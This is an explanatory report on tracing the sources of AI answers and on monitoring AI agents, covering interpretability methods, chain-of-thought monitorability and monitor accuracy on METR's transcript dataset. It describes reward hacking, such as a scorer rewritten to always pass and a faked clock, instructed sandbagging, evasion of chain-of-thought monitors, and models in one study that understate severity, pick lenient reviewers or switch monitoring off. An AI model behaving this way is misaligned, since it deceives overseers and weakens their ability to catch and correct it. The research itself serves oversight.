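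The program also doesn't show how the model chose its material. If it merges A and B but leaves out C, readers can't tell from the program whether the model considered the 25%. The model made that choice while writing the program, in an ordinary call that is no easier to explain than any other.

Wan and colleagues treat complex reasoning and inference across several facts as outside the current system's scope. The framework accepts new operations, so a developer could add one for arithmetic. The record would then include the division behind the 20%, if the model used that operation.

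### Tracing the steps inside a model

Most models don't write programs before they answer, so some researchers look for the steps in the activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have reached the answer, Austin, by combining two facts that the sentence doesn't contain (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin), or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

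To find out, the researchers drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output. They made it in four stages:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The substitute instead has 30 million *features*, few of which are active at once, and many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers named a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
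2. They ran the prompt through the substitute, adding corrections wherever its activations differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output, and removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

The result, in simplified form, looked like this:

```
Dallas  ──> Texas ──────────┐
                            ├──> Austin
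capital ──> say a capital ──┘
```

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model appeared to be using both routes.

Because the graph describes the substitute, it gives only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

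They then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same test as editing $40 million to $32 million, except that it changes an intermediate step instead of a document. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the change in the answer is good evidence that the model used the state to find the capital.

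The method doesn't work reliably enough for routine monitoring. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even in those examples, the graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The graphs are also limited for tracing documents because they take the model's attention patterns as given, and attention moves information from one part of the text to another. A graph for the revenue question might show that the figures in A and B contributed to "20%", but not why the model attended to them more than to the 25% in C.

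Labelling and grouping the features also takes a lot of human work, which other researchers have started to automate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, with the same structure but different content. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups the parts of a graph by their causes and effects and has a language model describe each group. The paper uses the capitals question as a test case because the mechanism behind it is unusually well understood. Researchers had found a very similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company.

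*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) comes closer to tracing sources. It describes graphs that cover a whole conversation turn instead of single tokens. The researchers had Claude write 12 paragraphs of instructions for a model and 8 questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" should depend on the paragraph that requires step-by-step solutions to math problems. In every case, the graph attributed a larger share of the influence to the intended paragraph than it did for a neutral question. This was an easy test because the paragraphs had little in common, whereas real documents overlap and contradict each other.

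### Asking another model to read the activations

Investigators often prefer to ask questions in plain English, such as "Which year's revenue did the model take from document A?" *LatentQA*, a method from 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Early versions handled narrow subjects, such as the instructions given to the model being studied or that model's beliefs about the user.

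Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general versions. They call such a model an *activation oracle*. It starts as a copy of the monitored model and works in three steps:

1. The monitored model processes some text, and software saves its activations from one layer.
2. The investigator writes a question for the oracle with a placeholder, such as a question mark, for each saved activation.
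3. While the oracle processes the question, software adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. The oracle then answers in words.

If *h* is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and *v* is the saved one, the new activation is:

```
h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)
```

The formula scales the saved activation to the same length as the oracle's own, so that the oracle can detect it without it overwhelming everything else.

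The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. In each, an oracle had to answer a question about a model's instructions, answer a yes-or-no question about a text (such as whether a review was positive), or predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

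They then tested whether the oracles could uncover secrets. In one test, Google's Gemma 2 9B had learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On three of four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method, including those that only questioned the model in clever ways.

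An investigator can use an oracle on a new subject without building a new tool. But an oracle that finds the secret word in one case out of five is usually wrong, and its wrong answers are written as fluently as its right ones.

### Does the oracle read the activations or guess from the prompt?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that, rather than from what the model did with it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this *text inversion* and warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that reconstructs the text can do as well as one that reads the model's reasoning.

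The problem is serious for provenance. Suppose the monitored model remembered the 20% growth rate from training. An oracle could detect from the activations that the context contained $40 million and $48 million, do the division itself, and report that the model had calculated the rate, which would be plausible but false. One of the oracle's three training tasks rewards skill at recovering context, since the oracle practises predicting the words that came just before the activations.

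The secret-word test partly answers the objection that the oracle may only be reconstructing the prompt. The word appears in neither the prompts nor the model's answers, and Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, before it learned to keep secrets. Even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would not reveal "moon", so the 21% is evidence that the oracle can get information from activations that isn't in the text. The 59% for hidden instructions is weaker evidence, because the prompt contained those instructions in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and the oracle might have reconstructed the encoded text and decoded it.

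In a different experiment, the researchers gave the same prompt to a model before and after additional training, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle only the difference. This removed most of the prompt's influence, so the difference mainly reflected the training. The oracle could identify, for example, that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, even though the prompt was harmless. It performed about as well as an existing method designed for this purpose.

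These results show that an oracle can do more than reconstruct text, but not that it does so when the text already suggests an easy answer, which is nearly always the case when the question is about documents in the context window. A direct check is to give an ordinary language model the same documents and question without the activations. If it answers as accurately as the oracle, the activations added nothing. A harder test would use two runs on identical documents, where editing had shown that the model calculated the figure in one run and remembered it in the other. A useful oracle should give different answers for the two runs.

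*Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds faults in the original training data and in the task of predicting nearby words. Its improvements include better example conversations, training on text the monitored model wrote, giving the oracle activations from several layers at once, and adding them at greater strength. It describes these as a partial solution and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task, which nobody has found yet.

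### Concepts that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a method that reads intermediate steps without a second language model. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Because the J-lens is a fixed calculation, it can't work out a plausible answer from the documents, as an oracle might.

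To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix, *J*. For an activation *h*, the basic calculation is:

```
word scores = W × J × h
```

*W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next words. The averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps concepts the model could mention in many situations.

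The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers replaced the part of the activation that represented "spider" with the equivalent for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated such swaps on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

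The swap might have changed the answer directly, because the representation of "spider" already contained some of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out the number.

The lens can also show several steps in order. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" with 49. In successive layers, 21 reached the top of the list, then 42, then 49. A similar sequence for the revenue question, with the difference of 8 appearing before 20, would be good evidence that the model had calculated the growth rate.

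The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens covers the *J-space*. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations but has a large effect on reasoning. For 90 questions with an unstated step, the researchers split the model's representation of that step into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, changed the answer as predicted 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also kept it from affecting the J-space.

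A word can appear in the J-space without the model using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Mentioning a concept in the prompt can also put it in the J-space. Finding "growth" or "revenue" there would therefore show very little about whether the model used them until someone tried a swap.

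A word's absence from the lens is equally inconclusive. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length or for something that depended on it. The model can also recall a single fact without the J-space, so a growth rate that it remembered from training might leave no trace there.

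The method is weak on numbers. In 192 trials, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another and tested whether the model's answer to a related question changed to match. It did in 76 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form the lens doesn't match. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and "$48 million" is more than one token.

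## Can the monitored model's own account of its sources be trusted?

The easiest way to find out where the 20% came from is to ask the model. It might reply, "I calculated it from documents A and B." A model's own statement of where its answer came from is called a *source report*. A model that writes out its reasoning may also have mentioned its sources in its chain of thought before answering. Neither account requires ablation or access to activations. But a model that got the 20% from its training data could write the same sentence about A and B, so an investigator needs to know what such accounts depend on.

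### What a source report depends on

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how a model produces its source report. They considered three possibilities:

- When someone asks about the source, the model looks at the document again and checks whether it contains the answer.
- The model compares the answer with what it learned in training. If it gave "Tokyo" as the capital of France, it can tell that the answer must have come from the document.
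- While answering, the model left information about the source in its stored intermediate state, and it uses that information when someone asks.

This stored state is the *key-value cache*. For each token the model processes, every layer saves two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much attention the model gives that token when processing later ones, and the value is the information it takes from the token. Both also depend on the text before the token. The same question, "What is the capital of France?", therefore leaves a different state after a document about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

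The researchers started with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and authors. For each fact they wrote seven one-sentence documents of equal length. A model read one document, answered a question, and then had to reply "context" if the answer came from the document or "knowledge" if it came from training. The expected results looked like this:

| Document | Answer | Source report |
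|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The experiments used two OLMo models and two Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In each run, the cache was edited after the model had answered but before it was asked about the source.

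In one set of edits, the researchers changed only the document. After a model had read the Tokyo sentence and answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant fact. The model still reported "context". After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, they inserted the sentence that gives Paris as the capital, and the model still reported "knowledge". None of these edits changed any of the four models' reports. The models could quote the new document when asked, but they didn't use it to work out the source.

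In another set, the researchers kept the document the same and replaced the state of the question and answer. They took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with the Paris document and one with the snow sentence, and copied the state from the first run into the second. The model now reported "context", although its only document was about snow. Copying in the other direction produced "knowledge", although the document gave the answer. The report matched the copied state in 100% of eligible runs for all four models. Copying the state from another run of the same type changed nothing.

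The transplant is strong evidence because everything else stayed the same: the document, the wording of the question and answer, and the model's parameters. A model that compared its answer with the document, or with its own knowledge, should have given the same report. The report must therefore depend on a trace of the earlier computation. The document affects the report by shaping that trace while the model answers.

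For the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues also found part of the trace. They calculated the average difference between the saved values after a supporting document and after an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, including reports about kinds of fact they had not used in the calculation. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1% of reports.

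The same adjustment could change the answer when the researchers applied it at a lower strength while the model was still answering. They gave the models the Tokyo sentence or similar ones, told them to follow the document, and pushed the values towards memory. OLMo switched to the remembered answer in 71% of cases and Qwen in 51%. When they told the models to prefer memory and pushed the values towards the document, OLMo switched to the document's answer in 85% of cases and Qwen in 73%. Random changes had little effect, except that they moved 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document. So the information behind the report has some connection with how the model chooses its source.

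These results suggest that an investigator should ask the model about its sources early. If the software running an agent drops a document to save space and reprocesses the remaining conversation, the model computes a new internal state for the question and answer, as if it had never read the document. It might then report "knowledge" as the source of a figure it copied from that document. A second model that reads the transcript doesn't have the original state either, so it has to infer the source from the text.

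### Why this does not show that source reports are accurate

Afendulev and colleagues explain what a source report depends on but don't claim that such reports are generally accurate. They kept only the runs in which the unedited model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so they could attribute any change to their edit. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified in most conditions, and 81–82% in the worst one, where the smaller OLMo model often refused to answer. Those shares are high, but they come from dialogues of under 300 tokens with a one-sentence document and one wording of the question about the source.

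The first row of the table is also hard to interpret. The model reads that the capital of France is Paris, which it already knew, and reports "context". The researchers treat that as the expected report, but the model may have answered from memory. The trace could represent the availability of a relevant document, the model's use of it, or both. The researchers leave this open. Separating the two still requires a test that deletes or edits the document.

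The transplants worked almost as well on Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted state. Nobody has yet tested the accuracy of source reports this way on ordinary retrieval, with several documents that overlap or conflict. The two labels, "context" and "knowledge", would also be too crude for a calculated 20%, since both would be partly right.

### Planted hints

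A chain of thought might seem a better record than an explanation given afterwards, because it comes before the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) first tested this by planting hints, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models trained to reason at length.

In a typical test, a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. The researchers ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Both papers found cases in which the model argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint that had probably led it there.

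A planted hint is a useful test of provenance because researchers can measure its influence. If the chain of thought leaves out a hint that influenced the answer, a monitor that relies on the chain of thought will list the wrong sources. The test can't show that an account is complete, though. A model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how it used it, for example by saying the hint was only a final check when the hint had determined the answer.

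These hints were artificial, and the models are now old, so the failure rates in the two papers are a poor guide to current systems. But the papers still show that a fluent and relevant chain of thought can leave out a source that changed the answer.

### Testing what a monitor can learn from the reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper presented at ICML 2026, tests whether a monitor can establish a particular fact about what the model did by reading its chain of thought. This is a more practical standard than requiring the chain of thought to describe the model's computation faithfully. The paper has three kinds of test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes a later study that ran six of the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on 12 models.

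- In an **intervention test**, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and confirm that the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to detect the influence of the change in the reasoning.
- In a **process test**, the model solves a problem that has only a few known routes to the answer, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to find those steps in the reasoning.
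- In an **outcome-property test**, researchers can tell from the final output whether it has some property, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning without access to the final answer.

Intervention tests are the most relevant to tracing sources because they measure whether a model's reasoning reveals a text that changed its answer. Outcome-property tests are closer to searching for misconduct.

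For outcome-property tests, the score combines recall with the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

```
score = √(recall × share of harmless cases not flagged)
```

A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and leaves 95% of the harmless ones unflagged scores √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, because it leaves none of the harmless cases unflagged.

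The OpenAI researchers found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. One likely reason is that the same action can serve different purposes. An agent may edit a test file to repair it or to make its own faulty code pass, and its reasoning may show which.

They also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But length isn't the only factor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a variant that refines many tokens at a time instead of writing them one by one. The variant wrote less reasoning in every test, but monitors did about as well with it as with the original.

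The monitor also did better when the researchers questioned the model after it had answered and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in reply. This fits the finding that a model's stored state contains information about how it answered. But the reply is new text, in which the model could also construct a justification it had not thought of before.

A model may also be able to control what it writes in its chain of thought and leave out whatever would give it away. *The First Few Tokens Matter* tests whether models that follow instructions about their reasoning, such as an instruction to leave something out, are harder to monitor. The relationship varied with the instruction and the monitorability test, so whether a model follows one such instruction doesn't reliably predict how well a monitor will do.

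### The missing answer key

To score a monitor, researchers have to know the right answer, and these tests often can't supply it for a single run. Suppose that a model answers B in 10% of runs without a hint and 50% with it. Some of the hinted runs would have ended in B anyway, and nobody can tell which. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out a way round this, which is to estimate the share of B answers that the hint caused:

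```
share caused by the hint = (50% − 10%) / 50% = 80%

score = share of B answers that the monitor
        attributes to the hint / 80%, up to a maximum of 1
```

A monitor that attributes 60% of the B answers to the hint scores 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. One that attributes 80% of them to the hint scores 1, even if the model would have chosen B anyway in some of those runs.

A good score is also too easy to get when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 10% to 11%, the monitor needs to flag only one B answer in 11. Researchers can drop the questions on which the hint barely matters, but those questions differ between models. Two models may then be scored on different questions, which makes a small difference between their scores hard to interpret.

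The other tests also have gaps. In a process test, a model may find a valid solution that the experts didn't list, and the monitor loses marks for not finding a listed one. In an outcome-property test, a coding task that seems impossible without cheating may have an honest solution that its designers missed. A monitor that correctly clears the model would then score worse than one that wrongly accuses it. The model may also never misbehave, which leaves no cases for a monitor to find. This happened on the one public dataset of this type that *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* covers.

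This is a serious objection to using the scores as guarantees, but a weaker one to using them to follow a trend, because faulty labels alone are unlikely to cause a large drop on the same tests.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported such a drop in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor, but because the gap appears when outputs of similar length are compared, shorter outputs do not fully explain Astra's lower scores.

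According to the card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the decrease means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it tried to get the model to evade the monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors in adversarial conditions. That conclusion is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it is more about Astra's ability to evade them than its tendency to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which it takes as a sign that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little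 reasoning.

That limit makes sense for misconduct, since a complicated attack may be hard to carry out without writing down the steps. It is less reassuring for source tracing, because a model needs very little reasoning to remember a growth rate or copy it from a document, and can do either without writing anything about it.

Changes in design could reduce the written record further. A *looped* model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes a word. Safety experts were alarmed by the use of this technique in OpenAI's Astra, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), but they worried more that other companies would take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*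 points out that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

### Models that report their own misbehaviour

A monitor would have less to search for if models reported their misbehaviour as it happened. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6 would do this. Each model had one tool for calling in a monitor and another for turning it off. To call a monitor, the model had to state the type and severity of the misbehaviour and the reason for the report, quote the relevant text, summarise the situation, and explain why it had chosen that monitor over another.

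The researchers used three temptations, with 50 cases of each. The first was a hint in a maths or science problem, and the second was a similar hint that looked like leaked material. In the third, the user asked for advice, and the model also had personal details about them, such as their age, that could bias its recommendation. GPT-5 read each whole session and decided whether it warranted a report.

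When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16% as many reports as were warranted. The figure rose to 87% when they had to use a tool at least once, and to 147% when their evaluation depended on it. Pressure also led the models to report more harmless sessions, which is why the figure can exceed 100%. Gpt-oss-120b, for example, filed reports in about 72% of sessions in one condition, although only about 57% warranted one.

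The paper's abstract states that the models never report high-severity misbehaviour, but its appendix supports only the narrower claim that no model ever labelled a report "high". The models did report serious cases, but they understated the severity. Of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high, the models labelled 474 "low". A team that sorts reports by the model's own severity label would therefore reach the serious ones last. A developer can partly correct for this by having another model reassess every report.

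When choosing who should review them, most models also preferred an AI monitor to a human. When offered an AI monitor and three human reviewers (junior, senior and lead), they mostly chose the AI or the junior, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter infer that models prefer the monitor they expect to be most lenient. But these models labelled nearly every lapse as minor, so they might have chosen the junior because they thought a junior reviewer was enough.

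In a further test, the first two attempts to use the chosen tool failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned monitoring off in 47% of runs when it had two monitors to choose from, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20–24% of runs. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the low rate of reporting to unwillingness, since the models are good at using tools. But the models may sometimes fail to recognise the misbehaviour. A model that adjusts its financial advice for a 68-year-old may be giving good advice, and it has no obvious reason to report itself. Which cases warranted a report also depends on GPT-5's judgement. The researchers told GPT-5 to assume that a model had used the hint if it gave the hinted answer without any written reasoning, which would count against a model that already knew the answer.

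Training may improve these rates. Golchin and Wetter cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool. The training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did. Self-reports can still only supplement other monitoring, because a deceptive model can leave things out of them.

### Reconstructing reasoning that the model never wrote

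Some models answer without writing any reasoning. Asking such a model to think step by step changes its input and may change its answer, so the new reasoning could belong to a different decision. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, try to recover the reasoning afterwards, without interfering with the original run:

1. Watson sets up a *surrogate*, which uses the same model and settings as the agent under study.
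2. It gives the surrogate the agent's input and output, and has it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. Some models can fill in the middle of a text directly. With others, Watson asks for step-by-step reasoning from the input and discards any attempt that ends in a different answer.
3. It uses leave-one-out ablation to measure how much each part of the original input affected the agent's output.
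4. Another model checks whether the reconstructed reasoning emphasises the parts of the input that had the most effect. Watson discards reasoning that fails and generates more, until it has enough. The researchers used at least ten accounts per task.
5. A further model summarises what the surviving accounts have in common.

The ablation in step 3 makes Watson's method better than asking the model for an explanation and believing it. If the reasoning depends on a document that had no effect on the answer, Watson should reject it. But many accounts can fit the same effects, and the surrogate has the answer before it starts. Watson produces a plausible account of how the model could have reached the answer, but the model may have reached it in another way.

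The researchers compared these accounts with reasoning that a model had written itself. They ran Qwen3-8B on 374 multiple-choice questions, once with written reasoning and once without, and applied Watson to the runs without it. The two runs gave the same answer to 307 questions. For 212 of those (69.1%), a judging model found Watson's account equivalent to the reasoning from the other run. Rombaut and colleagues suggest that where the two differed, Watson's account may have been more accurate, since written reasoning can also be unfaithful. The experiment can't settle this, because the written reasoning came from a separate run and neither text records what the model did in the run that Watson was explaining.

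The accounts may still help someone fix a fault. In one case, a coding agent was looking for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. According to Watson's account, the agent was focusing on the test files. After a developer told it that the bug was elsewhere, the agent found the right file. But the agent's own output had also pointed to the test files, so the developer might have given the same hint without Watson.

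In a larger comparison, a model wrote the hints, either from the agent's answer alone or from the answer and Watson's account. With the account, the coding agent AutoCodeRover found the right location in 75 of 103 tasks, compared with 71 without it. Another agent, OpenHands, found it in 34 of 57, compared with 33. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences on multiple-choice questions.

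On the revenue question, documents A and B could affect the answer whether the model calculated the 20% or only recalled it, so Watson could reconstruct the same calculation in either case.

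## How often are the monitor's findings right?

Researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy only on runs that people have already judged. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had begun using monitors in its evaluations but had no such runs to test them on, so it built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) (METR, 2025). MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks.

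METR mainly wanted examples of two behaviours. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a task or its scoring in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, one agent that had to speed up a training script skipped the training and submitted the original model. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill.

### How people labelled the transcripts

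MALT has four groups of transcripts:

| Group | Transcripts | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Problem behaviour that arose without instruction | 171 | all |
| Problem behaviour that METR instructed | 1,505 | all |
| Harmless | 1,014 | all |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | none, with an expected label error of 6% |

METR found the 171 natural cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model classify some transcripts. People then checked the results. Of these cases, 103 contained reward hacking. In another 32, the agent gave up early with plenty of resources left, which might be sandbagging but can also be innocent. METR found no clear case of serious sandbagging.

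METR therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, in several ways, and to avoid getting caught through its code or outputs. The model's reasoning often revealed the instruction, so METR had a second model rewrite those passages. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same editing step, so that a monitor couldn't pick out the staged runs by their style. Staff checked 100 runs and found no wrong edits.

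METR reports accuracy only for the transcripts that people reviewed. This matters because 6% of 8,229 runs is about 490, nearly three times the number of natural cases METR found. If a monitor correctly flagged one of those 490 runs, the test would count the flag as a false alarm.

### How many cases the monitors caught

METR's monitor reads a transcript in chunks, each with the first five messages repeated for context. It gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Because there were only about 100 cases of reward hacking, the 87% could be off by six or seven points either way by chance.

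Hall and Thompson reran the test in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a result of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71–81% for sandbagging. Newer models can't explain GPT-5's rise from 87%, because it was already METR's best monitor a year earlier. The rise might come from a different threshold, or from a different selection of transcripts, since METR has publicly released only 7,179 of them.

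In one case, every monitor in the rerun caught an agent, OpenAI's o3, that had rewritten its scoring function to always give a pass. The agent had written in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now count every submission as correct. According to OpenTools, the cases the monitors missed were subtler.

But monitors can also miss blatant cases. In METR's test, an agent that had to make code run faster altered the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and falsely reported that the agent had improved the code "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment".

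The score of 0 also means that no threshold would have caught this case without flagging every run. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, so lowering the threshold would probably catch few other missed cases.

When METR hid the agent's reasoning from the monitor, the monitor became less accurate at detecting sandbagging. Its accuracy on reward hacking changed little, although few of those runs had any visible reasoning. A faked solution usually leaves evidence in the code, but an agent that deliberately underperforms may just look less able.

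Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 as monitors, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the two studies would be comparable. A company that uses such a model has to decide how to handle runs that the monitor refuses to label. If the software records a refusal as "no problem found", nobody reviews the run, and a recall figure that leaves out refusals will be too high.

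### Why most alerts can still be false

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 2% were bad and about one alert in four was real. That share falls when misbehaviour is rarer, even with much better recall. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, 1% of them bad, and the monitor has 98% recall and the same 5% false positive rate.

```
true flags   = 98% of  1,000 bad runs      =   980
false flags  =  5% of 99,000 harmless runs = 4,950

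precision    = 980 / (980 + 4,950) = 17%
```

Reviewers have to read 5,930 transcripts to find 980 real cases, and they may become careless well before they finish. Better recall would hardly help, since the monitor already catches nearly all of the real cases. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% with no loss of recall.

Precision also depends on how often the monitored model misbehaves, which varies enormously. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 test scenarios. The rates ran from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the monitor in the illustration watched models with those rates, its precision would be:

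| Share of runs that are bad | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 14% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 46% |
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 97% |

These rates come from tests and are unlikely to match everyday use, but the comparison shows why a vendor can't promise a specific precision without knowing the customer's agents. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40%. The monitor in the illustration would have the same precision if about 3.3% of runs were bad.

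### Estimating how common a behaviour is

The same 5,930 flags can give a good estimate of how many runs were bad, even though most of the flags are wrong. If *p* is the share of bad runs, then:

```
share flagged = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

so

p = (share flagged − false positive rate)
    / (recall − false positive rate)

  = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01
```

The calculation recovers the true rate of 1% without identifying which runs are bad. It requires only the number of false alarms, which is fairly predictable over 100,000 runs, so chance would move the estimate by only about 0.15 percentage points. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

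Hall and Thompson similarly conclude from their results that the models they tested are unsuitable where someone has to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, but extremely useful for measuring how common it is.

That second judgement depends on knowing the error rates, which may shift when the monitor moves from test transcripts to real ones. In the illustration, small shifts have these effects if the company keeps using the old rates in the formula:

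| Change in actual use | Runs flagged | Estimated share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,930 | 1.0% |
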